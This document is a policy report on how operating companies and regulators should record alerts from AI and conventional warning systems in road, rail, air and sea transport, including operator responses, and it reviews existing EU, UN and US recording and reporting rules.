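# Transparency standards for AI alerts and operator responses in safety-critical transport

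## The eight cases a transparency standard has to cover

An alerting system watches for danger and warns a person who can act on it. Transport has relied on such systems for decades. A cockpit warning sounds when an aircraft is flying towards high ground, and a screen in a control centre flashes when two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. Both are conventional automation, in which engineers specify in advance the conditions that trigger an alert. Newer systems often use machine learning, in which developers train the software on examples instead of specifying every condition. Rail Vision, for instance, offers a deep-learning detector that looks for people, vehicles and other obstacles on the line and warns the train driver by sight and sound, according to company claims relayed in HeadTopics' *Rail Vision KI-System gegen Bahn-Hindernisse bei 4 Mio. Pfund Schaden*.

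The operator is the person who receives the alert and can act on it. Operators include drivers, pilots, signallers, air traffic controllers and track engineers who receive lists of possible rail faults. The operating company is the railway, airline, port or fleet that runs the service. Legal texts sometimes use these words differently. In the US federal rules on reporting aircraft accidents, eCFR's *Definitions* describes an "operator" as anyone who causes or authorises the operation of an aircraft, such as its owner, which is much closer to the operating company.

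A transparency standard for these systems specifies what the operating company must record about alerts, responses and silence, and who may see the record. The company itself needs the record to find out whether the system is worth its cost and whether staff act on the alerts.

Regulators need transparency when they decide how far automation may replace people. FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* describes a five-year waiver under which the US Federal Railroad Administration lets railroads cut some visual track inspections where they also use automated ones. The automated inspections use lasers, cameras and other sensors, but not necessarily machine learning. In return, people must verify the key findings and the railroads must share data. The industry association says automated inspection is better than visual inspection alone. Critics, including some rail unions,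 say it misses defects a trained worker would spot. Settling this disagreement requires records of what each method found and missed.

Accident investigators need evidence from before the accident. *Track irregularity seen at site of UK train derailment*, in The Straits Times, reported that a passenger train derailed near Lewes in southern England in August 2026, seriously injuring two people, and that investigators found a track irregularity in CCTV images from immediately before the derailment. The article doesn't mention an alerting system, but where one is in use, records of when it did and didn't issue alerts are part of the same evidence. The standard also has to cover the public, who travel on these services and otherwise have only what companies and newspapers choose to publish.

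### Alert, response, outcome

Three yes-or-no facts describe any encounter between an alerting system and its operator: whether the system alerted, whether the operator acted, and whether an incident followed. An incident is an accident or other harmful event that actually occurred, and any case without one is uneventful. Together, the three facts give eight cases, and the table has a hypothetical example of each.

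| | An incident followed | No incident followed |
|---|---|---|
| **The system alerted and the operator heeded the alert** | A collision warning sounds in a lorry. The driver brakes, but too late, and hits the car ahead. | A terrain warning sounds in a cockpit. The pilots climb and clear the ridge. |
| **The system alerted and the operator did not heed the alert** | An alarm on a ship's bridge warns of shallow water. The officer on watch blames the sensor, and the ship runs aground. | A screen warns a controller about two converging aircraft. The controller sees that one is already turning away and leaves them alone. |
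| **The system was silent and the operator acted unprompted** | A train driver sees a fallen tree that no detector has picked up, brakes, and still strikes it. | A signaller notices a lorry stuck on a level crossing, though the obstacle detector has given no alert, and holds the train. |
| **The system was silent and the operator did not act** | An inspection system gives no alert for a cracked rail, nobody looks further, and a train derails there. | A train runs its usual route over sound track. |

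The two lower rows have no alert, so the response there records whether the operator acted unprompted or did not act. A form that asks only whether the operator complied with the alert has no sensible answer for half the table. In psychology, *On the relation between reliance and compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) draws a similar distinction between compliance, the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, and reliance, the tendency not to act as long as there is no alert. A driver can comply well but rely on the system dangerously, braking at every warning but no longer watching the road between warnings.

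Different system faults also affect operators' behavior differently. In a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *ATC Signaling Systems*, Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020) expect an operator who gets many false alerts to start ignoring them. An operator whose system tends to miss things, such as a baggage scanner that fails to detect weapons, is more likely to start checking other data. A log of only the responses to alerts would show the first change but not the second.

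Operators do not always wait for the alert. Ruskin and colleagues cite an archival study of conflict alerts, the conventional warnings about aircraft on converging paths, in which controllers frequently dealt with a potential conflict before the alert came. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, examined such cases, along with others in which controllers responded to the alert but waited until they had more information. An action in the same minute as an alert may therefore not be a response to it. If a controller turns an aircraft away and the alert sounds five seconds later, a log without times will make it look as if the controller heeded the alert. The sensible rule is to go by the moment of the action, which in this example means recording that the controller acted unprompted, because the system had not yet alerted.

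### Whether a hazard was really there

Two events on the British railway in 2026 fall in the same cell of the table. London North Eastern Railway (LNER) runs long-distance passenger trains on the East Coast Main Line, and Network Rail maintains the track. In January 2026 LNER fitted two trains with Automated Intelligent Video Review (AIVR), which scans the track through cameras under the train. LNER's *Keeping customers moving* (2026) reports that the system soon found a minor fault near Retford that could have become a larger one. Engineers repaired it overnight without delaying any passengers.

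In the other event, a train's track-inspection system flagged a snake crossing the line as a possible rail defect. LNER's communications director, Stuart Thomas, posted the system's picture. Antena 3's *Inteligența Artificială a confundat un șarpe care traversa o cale ferată* reproduces the post, dated 3 July 2026. Railway Pro's *AI mistook a snake for a rail defect*, which describes AIVR as an AI system, found no report of any disruption. It does not name whoever examined the image, but somebody looked closely enough to recognise a snake, which was all the alert required.

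Both events are therefore "alert, heeded, no incident", yet only the Retford alert found a fault. To tell them apart, a record needs to include a fourth fact, whether a hazard was present. A hazard is a real danger present at the time, whether or not anyone notices it or harm follows. Adding this fact divides each case without an incident into two, one with a hazard and one without.

| No incident followed, and... | A hazard was present | No hazard was present |
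|---|---|---|
| **the operator heeded an alert** | The alert was useful, as near Retford | False alert, as with the snake |
| **the operator did not heed an alert** | The danger passed by luck or without help | The operator rightly dismissed a false alert |
| **the operator acted unprompted** | The operator caught a missed hazard | The precaution was unnecessary |
| **neither system nor operator did anything** | Nobody caught a missed hazard | Ordinary running |

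A false alert is an alert the system gives when no hazard is present, and a missed hazard is one for which it gives no alert. Some of the uneventful cases with a hazard are near misses, events that came close to being incidents but caused no harm. Others never came that close. Engineers dealt with the Retford fault, for example, while it was still minor.

The cases in which an incident followed also need the fourth fact, which is whether the hazard existed when an alert could still have helped. A driver may brake hard for a false alert and be hit from behind, so that the response itself causes the harm. Or a tree may fall seconds before the train arrives, too late for any system to have warned of it.

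Somebody usually has to go and look to confirm a defect, and until then an alert is only a reason to check. Railway staff call an unconfirmed defect a "suspect". In a press release from Machines With Vision (2026), a vendor that makes equipment for locating such defects, a Network Rail manager says that there are thousands of suspects every year and that a crew on site used to need about an hour to find each one.

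Sometimes nobody can tell, even afterwards, whether an alert or the response to it was appropriate. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a hospital study of prescribing alerts, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed samples from 382 alerts and judged both the alert and the doctor's response. They had to add a "nondecidable" category because the software did not collect doctors' reasons for overriding an alert. Transport records need the same option, or staff will enter "no hazard" when they mean that nobody checked.

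Nuisance alerts, which are correct by the system's own rules but give the operator no useful information, are harder to sort because some are also false alerts. Ruskin and colleagues give the example of a smoke detector set off by burnt toast. The detector has worked properly, since there is smoke, but people call the alarm false because they expected it to mean fire, so it is both a nuisance alert and a false alert. A conflict alert about two aircraft that the controller is already separating is a nuisance alert but not a false one, because the danger is real.

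Official definitions of alert types differ. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance for aircraft designers, uses "false alert" only for alerts caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. An operating company using that definition would report fewer false alerts than a company that counted every alert without a hazard behind it, and readers comparing the two would draw the wrong conclusion. The count matters because, as the FAA warns, crews who get frequent false or nuisance alerts may ignore a real one.

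With the hazard on record, two rates become possible:

- precision = alerts that pointed to a real hazard ÷ all alerts
- miss rate = hazards on which the system stayed silent ÷ all hazards

If a track-inspection system gives 200 alerts in a year and engineers confirm a fault behind 50 of them, its precision is 25%. If foot patrols find another 10 faults that the system did not flag, it missed 10 of the 60 known faults, a miss rate of about 17%. The true miss rate may be higher because some faults may remain undiscovered. Engineers can measure precision by checking every alert, but they need another way of finding hazards to estimate the miss rate.

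Neither calculation is possible from the figures LNER has published for a sister system, the Pantograph Damage Assessment System (PANDAS). PANDAS uses machine learning to analyse how overhead wires interact with the pantograph, the arm on a train's roof that draws current from them. LNER credits it with the removal of 19 overhead-line defects in 12 months. Network Rail engineers believe these defects could have led to at least four serious failures, each typically causing over 4,000 minutes of delay, from which LNER calculates that 11 days of delay were avoided. The 19 defects are the useful alerts, but LNER does not give the number of alerts that turned up no defect, or of defects found some other way. The 11 days also rest on the engineers' judgement of what would have happened.

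### What reports triggered by harm leave out

Many reporting duties are triggered by harm, though the exact trigger varies by mode of transport. Such duties produce records only for the left-hand column of the first table, so they would miss both the Retford repair and the snake. Investigators who rely on these records will find every ignored alert that ended in a crash but none that operators rightly dismissed, so they cannot judge how dangerous it is to ignore an alert. The records also omit cases where attentive operators prevented harm and hazards that nobody caught but that happened to do no damage.

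"Incident" often also covers events that could have caused harm. The US aviation definition includes any occurrence, other than an accident, that affects or could affect safety. Article 3 of the EU's rail safety directive likewise excludes accidents and defines incidents as other occurrences that affect safe operation. For near-miss reporting at sea, the standards body ASTM (2023) includes both events that led to a loss and events that reasonably could have. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* instead limits "AI incident" to events involving actual harm and calls an event with only potential harm an "AI hazard". A cracked rail is a hazard in the ordinary sense, whether or not any AI is nearby, but it is not an "AI hazard" in the OECD's sense.

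Even within European rail, "incident" has no single meaning. The *RNE Glossary* (2025), published by ERA, the EU's rail agency, lists four definitions, one of which covers any unplanned event that disrupts train operations and needs action to manage the trains.

A week before the Retford alert, a train driver in Cambridgeshire reported a track defect that led to over 10,000 delay minutes and a full day of disruption. LNER mentions no injuries. This was an incident if delay counts as harm, but an uneventful case with a hazard if only injury and damage count. LNER does not say whether either of the trains with AIVR had passed over the spot beforehand. If neither had, this was not a case of the system failing to alert, because it had no chance to detect the defect.

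Wider definitions help, but they add only the uneventful cases where somebody recognised a danger. They would still leave out the snake, the alerts that operators correctly dismissed, and all the ordinary running needed for comparison.

### What machine learning changes

The eight cases are the same whatever technology produces the alert, but technologies differ in how much an outsider can work out without the record.

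For conventional systems, the FAA asks designers to establish how they will decide which conditions call for an alert, and gives an overheating engine and windshear as examples. Once engineers have set a threshold, anyone with the rule and the sensor readings can check whether an alert should have sounded. An unwelcome alert then means either that something broke or that the rule was badly chosen.

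A system that has learned from examples has no such rule. Its developers can measure how often it alerts on a set of test images, but they cannot write out in advance exactly which new images will trigger it. This makes the snake alert hard to classify. Nothing in Railway Pro's account suggests that a camera or computer had failed, so the alert does not fit the FAA's description of a false alert. It is also hard to call it a nuisance alert, because that would mean the system was "functioning as designed", and it is hard to say what the design required for snakes.

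Software updates add to the problem. Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, reports that the European Commission's groundwork for the EU's AI Act named opacity, data dependency, and continuous adaptation and unpredictability among the features of AI that justify regulation. The list covers AI in general, and a transport system need not adapt continuously. A supplier may install a trained model that stays fixed until the next version. But that version may alert on images that the old one did not flag, and no longer alert on others that it did.

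When conventional software changes, an engineer can read the altered rule and predict which alerts will appear or disappear, but with a learned model the operating company has to run the new version on old recordings or watch what happens in service. It can do either only if it has kept the uneventful cases. It also needs to record which version was running each time, because a precision figure for one version is weak evidence about the next.

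Conditions on the line can shift the figures even when the software does not change. LNER fitted AIVR in January, when British snakes are hibernating, so a precision figure from that winter would not have accounted for snakes.

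## What existing rules already require

No rule in force in December 2026 requires an operating company to record all eight cases. Some rules require a report to an authority after a particular kind of event, usually one that caused harm. Others require a device that records continuously, including during uneventful operation. Most of these devices overwrite their memory within hours or weeks, and outsiders rarely see the data unless there has been an accident. A few rules, in aviation and at level crossings, require a report because an alert sounded or failed to sound, whatever happened next.

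### Logs and incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals more directly than any other law with alerting systems built on machine learning. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current definition of an AI system. Such a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations, so conventional alarms generally fall outside the Act.

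Under the Act, a "provider" develops a system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" uses it. In transport, the deployer is usually the operating company. The Act's term "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers and others in the supply chain, but not the employee who receives the alert.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use.

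The article sets minimum log fields for only one group, remote biometric identification systems such as face recognition. These systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The start and end times show how long the system was running, which makes it possible to calculate rates such as matches per hour. A system that alerts a motorway control room to stopped vehicles has no such minimum. Its supplier could log the time of each alert, leave out the software version and the operator's response, and argue that it had complied.

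Article 12 is least clear about cases in which the system gives no alert. It concerns "events", and a camera that detects nothing unusual records an event only if its designers decided to log one. A regulator could reasonably argue that the article's first purpose, identifying risky situations, can't be met with a log that omits missed hazards. A standard that lists the fields to be logged would settle the matter.

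Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. An operating company may have no logs of its own if they are stored on the supplier's servers. In that case the duty to keep them falls on the supplier, and the company needs a contract that gives it a copy.

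Under Article 21 of the EU AI Act, authorities can obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request, but the Act does not give the public access to them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on AI, but it makes an exception for critical infrastructure, which includes road traffic.

Article 73 concerns serious incidents. As Osborne Clarke's text defines it, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the following:

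- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of an AI system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, as soon as the provider establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, or within ten days if someone died and two days if critical infrastructure was disrupted. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authority. Providers that already have an equivalent reporting duty under other EU law need to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

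The causal link determines which of the eight cases Article 73 covers. Suppose the motorway system misses a stopped lorry and a car hits it, killing the driver. This looks like a malfunction that led to a death, so the provider should report it. If the system did alert the control room but the operator dismissed the alert before the same crash, the provider could conclude that its system worked and that it has nothing to report. The word "indirectly" leaves that conclusion open to dispute, for instance if the operator had already dismissed forty false alerts that morning. Under either reading, Article 73 does not cover cases without an incident.

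### Which transport systems the Act reaches

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, or because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws in Annex I.

Annex III lists safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, so the motorway system could be high-risk. It does not list railway signalling, air traffic control or vessel traffic services.

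Most transport products fall under Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists the EU laws on cars and lorries, motorcycles, tractors, rail interoperability and marine equipment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (the Digital Omnibus on AI) confirms that only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk systems in those products. None of these articles requires logging, log retention or incident reporting in ordinary service. Articles 12, 19, 26 and 73 therefore do not apply to a deep-learning obstacle detector that forms part of a train.

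The gap should narrow. According to the Omnibus's recitals, the laws in Section B will "in due course" incorporate requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, including the article on logging. The recitals give no date.

The AI Act's aviation entry in Section B covers drone design, and the Act affects crewed aircraft only by amending the EU's main aviation regulation. When the European Commission adopts aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. The Omnibus extends this duty to more parts of the aviation regulation. Section 2 includes Article 12, so future aviation rules should cover logging. Articles 19, 26 and 73 are elsewhere in the Act, so the Commission has no similar duty to carry over the six-month minimum for keeping logs or the incident reports.

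The Commission has less freedom with machinery, such as port cranes. The Omnibus also moved machinery into Section B, but it requires new machinery safety rules, applicable by 2 August 2028, that reflect Article 19 on keeping logs, Article 73 on incidents and the requirements in Section 2. Anyone negotiating equivalent rules for transport could ask for the same provisions.

Tests are another partial exception. Under the new Article 60a, EU countries may let companies test Section B products with high-risk AI in real conditions, following a plan agreed with the authority. Countries that do so must apply most of the Act's existing rules on such tests, including the duty to report serious incidents. The Act's reporting duty could therefore be stricter while an AI system is being tested on a train than after it enters service.

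The Omnibus also redefined "safety component" to cover any component whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The definition excludes systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

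The provider determines a system's intended purpose. Two providers could sell nearly identical camera software to a motorway control room, one to detect stopped vehicles before someone hits them and the other to keep traffic flowing. The first product is plainly a safety component. The second is a safety component only if its failure would endanger people. That may depend on whether the control room still looks for stopped vehicles by other means, which the operating company knows better than the provider does.

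The duties on logs do not apply yet. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as road-traffic management, and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. It did not change when Article 73 applies, but that article covers providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus also postponed the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk.

A supplier that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", which broadly means an unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose. Suppliers will have to work out whether retraining a detector on new images counts as one. Systems intended for use by public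 authorities, which run many traffic control rooms, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring after sale, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The guidance may be the first official document to suggest which alert data a provider should collect. Until then, an operating company can most reliably get useful logs by specifying them when it buys the system.

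### Road vehicles: recorders in Europe and the UN rules

The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires new vehicles to have systems that warn drowsy or distracted drivers, but it forbids companies to keep a record of those warnings. The systems may retain only the data they need for their immediate purpose, must delete it immediately after processing, and may never give third parties access to it. A fleet manager therefore cannot use the mandatory system to find out how often drivers ignored a drowsiness warning.

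The same regulation requires an event data recorder, which stores data such as speed, braking and the state of the car's safety systems from shortly before, during and immediately after a collision. These data can show something about both the system and the driver, but the recorder captures only collisions. Authorities may use the data only for accident research and analysis, and the recorder must not store anything that would identify the individual vehicle or its owner.

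The UN's technical rules for event data recorders have a similar limit. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, shows that the proposed text excludes the vehicle identification number, the location, user information, and the date and time of the event. These exclusions protect privacy but make it difficult to match a recording with an alert in another log.

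UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, is a much better model for recording alerts. It governs automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed until it alerts the driver to take over. The car must record each of these alerts and the reason for it. It must also record when and how the driver switched off or overrode the system, as well as emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions.

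Each entry has a date and time and identifies the software version. The record covers requests to the driver whether or not the driver obeyed them and whether or not a crash followed. It contains little information about hazards the car failed to detect, unless the driver intervened. The data stay in the vehicle, and the newest entries replace the oldest when the memory is full. National law determines who may read the data.

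For driver assistance systems, which the driver must supervise throughout, UN Regulation 171 has since 2024 required manufacturers to monitor safety-critical occurrences and report them to the authority that approved the vehicle.

In June 2026 the UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted two texts on automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set conditions. Draft UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement, including EU members, Britain and Japan. A similar Global Technical Regulation is for countries under a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States and China. Those countries must put it through their own rule-making before it binds anyone.

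Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it becomes binding six months later unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

Japan's representative told the forum that both texts rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and in-service reporting than on tests with strict pass marks, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Safety oversight therefore depends more on in-service reports than it would under a conventional approval. The draft agreed in January required manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences and vehicles to record safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*.

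The details are not final. A draft table on data storage, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require storing images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after a triggering event. Which images are kept would depend on what counts as a trigger. If only a collision or hard braking does, a car that passes a pedestrian without detecting him would store no images.

In October the European Commission proposed changes to the reporting rules, along with recovery plans for fleet-wide failures, according to another GlobalAutoRegs entry. A Chinese representative said China's national rules would build on the global text and add more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

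These rules make the manufacturer responsible for the record, and reports go to the approval authority. Another proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would give the authority 14 days to upload reports of critical incidents to DETA, a database shared by approval authorities. A company operating automated buses would have no automatic right to see the data its own vehicles had reported, and should secure that right in the purchase contract.

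### The US Standing General Order

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports under its Standing General Order 2021-01, the third amended version of which took effect on 16 June 2025. NHTSA's May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, gives the fullest account of how the order now works.

The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. It requires 106 named companies to report crashes. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The order does not cover cars that have only collision or lane-departure warnings, even if the warning performed badly.

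Companies have five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers any crash after which a vehicle needed towing. Companies report less serious crashes involving these systems monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle did the striking. The duty to report starts when the company hears of an alleged crash, even if it has not verified it.

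These requirements concern the incident column of the eight cases. The reporting criteria depend on whether the system was engaged and how severe the crash was, so they don't distinguish a crash after an ignored warning from a crash after no warning. A company can explain the difference in the free-text narrative.

During the 2026 consultation, NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses or "successful automated interventions", saying this would increase the burden on industry. It also declined to collect total fleet mileage, because it intends the order to give early warning of defects, not to compare technologies. It can ask for mileage when it investigates.

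Without mileage figures, nobody can tell from the crash reports whether a manufacturer with 50 crashes is doing worse than one with five. The reporting burden is a fair concern, since NHTSA already expects about 9,600 reports a year at two hours each. But recording uneventful cases automatically and reporting only totals would take far less time than filing a two-hour form for each.

The order's strong point is public access to the reports. NHTSA publishes them with monthly updates, after removing personal information and anything companies claim is confidential business information. It does not require independent verification, but it does check police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints for crashes that companies failed to report. Companies no longer have to file a report for a month without crashes. This saves work, but readers of the public file can no longer tell whether a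 company had no crashes that month or forgot to report.

The order's reporting requirement also depends on valid approval from the Office of Management and Budget, because under US law nobody has to answer a federal request for information without it. NHTSA last received a three-year approval in March 2023 and requested reinstatement in the May 2026 notice. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The transport department also committed to continued oversight of crash reporting in its September 2026 strategy, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*.

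### Aviation

Aviation comes closest to covering the uneventful cases. Almost all the systems concerned are conventional automation.

EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and others to report listed occurrences to their organisation within 72 hours. The organisation has another 72 hours to inform the national authority, and the reports go into a European central database. The law protects people who report and restricts access to the details, so the public mostly sees totals and trends.

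Implementing Regulation 2015/1018 lists some alerts as reportable occurrences. These include resolution advisories from the airborne collision avoidance system, which instruct pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and "genuine" warnings from the system that detects approaching terrain. Pilots must report these alerts whether or not they followed them, and even if the flight continued normally. They don't have to report a false terrain warning under that item, so the warnings' precision can't be calculated from the database. Near collisions are reportable even if no system gave an alert, so the reports cover some hazards that the systems missed, but only those that somebody noticed.

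The equivalent US rule is narrower. Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of a resolution advisory if the aircraft was on an instrument flight plan and following the advisory was necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision.

EU rules require airlines to run a flight data monitoring programme for aeroplanes with a maximum take-off weight above 27,000 kg. Software scans data from routine flights for events such as terrain warnings, steep descents and late landings. Because the data include the pilots' control inputs, an analyst can see whether the aircraft climbed after a warning and how many seconds that took. The data also cover flights without any alert, so analysts can calculate how often alerts occur, which they cannot do from occurrence reports alone. The airline holds the data, and regulators do not routinely receive them. Similar programmes are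 voluntary in the United States.

The crash-protected flight data recorder on an airliner typically keeps only the last 25 hours of data. After an accident or serious incident, EU rules require the airline to preserve the original data for 60 days, unless investigators direct otherwise.

The International Civil Aviation Organization's standards require air traffic services to keep their automatic recordings, including radar data, for at least 30 days. An investigator can use these recordings to reconstruct what a controller could have seen. The standards do not require a separate list of conflict alerts with the controller's response to each.

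The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting rules for machine learning. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published in November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and guidance on how companies can meet them. EASA's earlier concept paper on machine learning treated recording for everyday safety monitoring and for accident investigation as separate needs. The distinction is useful because accident investigators need detailed data about a few minutes, while monitoring requires a modest amount of data about every flight.

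### Rail

US federal rules require an event recorder on the lead locomotive of any train that runs faster than 30 miles per hour. It stores the last 48 hours of data, including speed, brake and throttle use, the horn, and safety-critical messages that the driver is shown and must obey. The record therefore contains some alerts and the driver's response to them, on uneventful trips as well as before a crash. The railroad must preserve the data for a year after an accident that it has to report to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), but the recorder overwrites data from ordinary trips.

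The EU's technical rules on rail operation are more explicit about alerts. Trains must record emergency braking, speed, signals passed at danger and any override of the train control system. If a train has on-board alarm systems related to safe running, it must also record their detections. Because the wording does not depend on the technology, the rule could cover an obstacle detector fitted to the train, even though the AI Act's logging article does not apply. The rule does not cover hazards that the alarm missed.

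EU railways also report annual totals of "precursors" to accidents, which include broken rails, buckled track, broken wheels and axles, and signals passed at danger. The European rail agency publishes these figures, which count dangerous conditions that did no harm. They do not show which broken rails an inspection system had flagged beforehand. Adding that information would give a miss rate for broken rails.

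Level crossings are the most useful precedent. Their lights and barriers are a conventional alerting system, with the road driver as operator. Under US federal rules, an "activation failure" occurs when the warning fails to indicate an approaching train at least 20 seconds before it arrives. The railroad must report every such failure to the Federal Railroad Administration within 15 days, even if no vehicle was near the crossing. The rules also define a "false activation", in which a fault sets off the warning. Railroads must respond to credible reports of both kinds of fault and keep records of their responses for at least a year.

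The law on railroad crossings requires a company to report when its warning system fails to activate, even if no accident results. These failures are easy to identify because the railroad knows independently that a train passed. If a system that detects fallen trees misses one, someone has to find the tree before the failure can be reported.

### Ships

The international convention on safety at sea, SOLAS, requires a voyage data recorder on passenger ships and on cargo ships of 3,000 gross tonnage or more. Recorders installed since July 2014 keep 48 hours of data in their protected capsules and 30 days on a separate internal medium. They store the ship's position, speed and heading, the radar picture, conversations on the bridge, the status of mandatory bridge alarms, and rudder and engine orders and the responses to them.

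A ship's voyage data recorder can show when a shallow-water alarm sounded, what the officer on watch said about it, and whether the ship turned. Its bridge audio captures the reason for dismissing an alert, which few other recorders do. Older recorders may keep only 12 hours of data.

The shipowner owns the data and must make them available to accident investigators. If there is no accident, the data are lost after a month, and no rule requires anyone to extract the alarms first. The rules allow the company to extract them, and a fleet that copied its alarm data every month would have a record of alerts from ordinary voyages, though the bridge audio raises privacy problems.

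The International Safety Management Code requires shipping companies to have procedures for crews to submit written reports of accidents, hazardous situations and departures from the safety system. Companies must investigate these reports, which stay within the company unless an inspector or auditor asks for them.

### The rules against the eight cases

Most of these rules treat heeded and ignored alerts the same, and treat cases without an alert the same whether or not the operator acted. The table therefore combines each pair, and the operator response column shows whether a reader could still tell the two apart. "Part" means the rule covers only some of these cases.

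| Rule | Alert, incident | Alert, no incident | Silence, incident | Silence, no incident | Operator's response | Who keeps the record, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act logs** (road-traffic management, from December 2027) | Yes | Yes | Part, depending on design | Part, depending on design | Not required | Provider and deployer, at least six months |
| **AI Act incident reports** | Part, if the system contributed | No | Part, if the system contributed | No | Not specified | Provider reports to the authority |
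| **EU event data recorder** (cars) | Yes, in a collision | No | Yes, in a collision | No | Braking and other inputs | Vehicle, for accident research only |
| **UN Regulation 157** (lane keeping) | Yes | Yes | Part | Part, if the driver intervened | Yes | Vehicle, until overwritten |
| **UN Regulation 185** (not yet in force) | Part | Part | Part | Part | Depends on the data stored | Manufacturer reports to the authority |
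| **US Standing General Order** | Yes, above a threshold | No | Yes, above a threshold | No | Free text only | NHTSA, which publishes it monthly |
| **EU aviation occurrence reports** | Yes | Part, for genuine alerts on the list | Yes | Part, if somebody noticed | In the narrative | Organisation and authorities |
| **EU flight data monitoring** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Control inputs | Airline |
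| **US locomotive recorder** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Brake, throttle and horn | Railroad, 48 hours, or a year after a reportable accident |
| **EU train recording** | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Emergency braking and overrides | Train company |
| **EU rail precursor totals** | No | Part, as totals | No | Part, as totals | No | Authorities, published yearly |
| **US level-crossing reports** | No | Part, for false activations | Yes | Yes, if a train was approaching | No | FRA for failures, and railroad records for at least a year |
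| **Voyage data recorder** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rudder, engine and bridge audio | Shipowner, 30 days on newer models |
| **Ship safety management reports** | Yes | Part, if somebody reported | Yes | Part, if somebody noticed | In the narrative | Shipping company |

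## What to record about an alert

None of these rules lists everything a useful record of one alert should contain, though UN Regulation 157 comes closest. A fuller list can be derived from the steps of an alert. Sensors detect something, software decides that it calls for an alert, a screen or loudspeaker presents the alert, and later the alert ends. Any of these steps can go wrong, and the record should let an investigator find out which one did.

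| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| **Time of detection** | When did the system first register the possible hazard? |
| **Time of presentation** | When could the operator first have seen, heard or felt the alert? |
| **Software version** | Which program, trained model and settings were running? |
| **Threshold in force** | How strong did the evidence have to be before the system alerted? |
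| **Sensor inputs, or a pointer to them** | What did the cameras, radar or other sensors pick up? |
| **Confidence score** | How strongly did the software rate this detection? |
| **Type and severity shown** | What did the alert tell the operator, and how urgent did it look or sound? |
| **Channel** | Did the alert use sound, light, vibration or a combination? |
| **Confirmation of display** | Did the alert actually appear? |
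| **End time and reason** | How long did the alert last, and what stopped it? |

The record also needs a reference number, the vehicle and its location, so that staff can match it with the record of what the operator did next.

Recording both the time of detection and the time of the alarm shows how much delay the system caused. Suppose a detector registers a stopped car and takes two seconds to sound the alarm, and the driver brakes one second after that. A log with only the time of detection would make the driver's reaction time appear to be three seconds instead of one.

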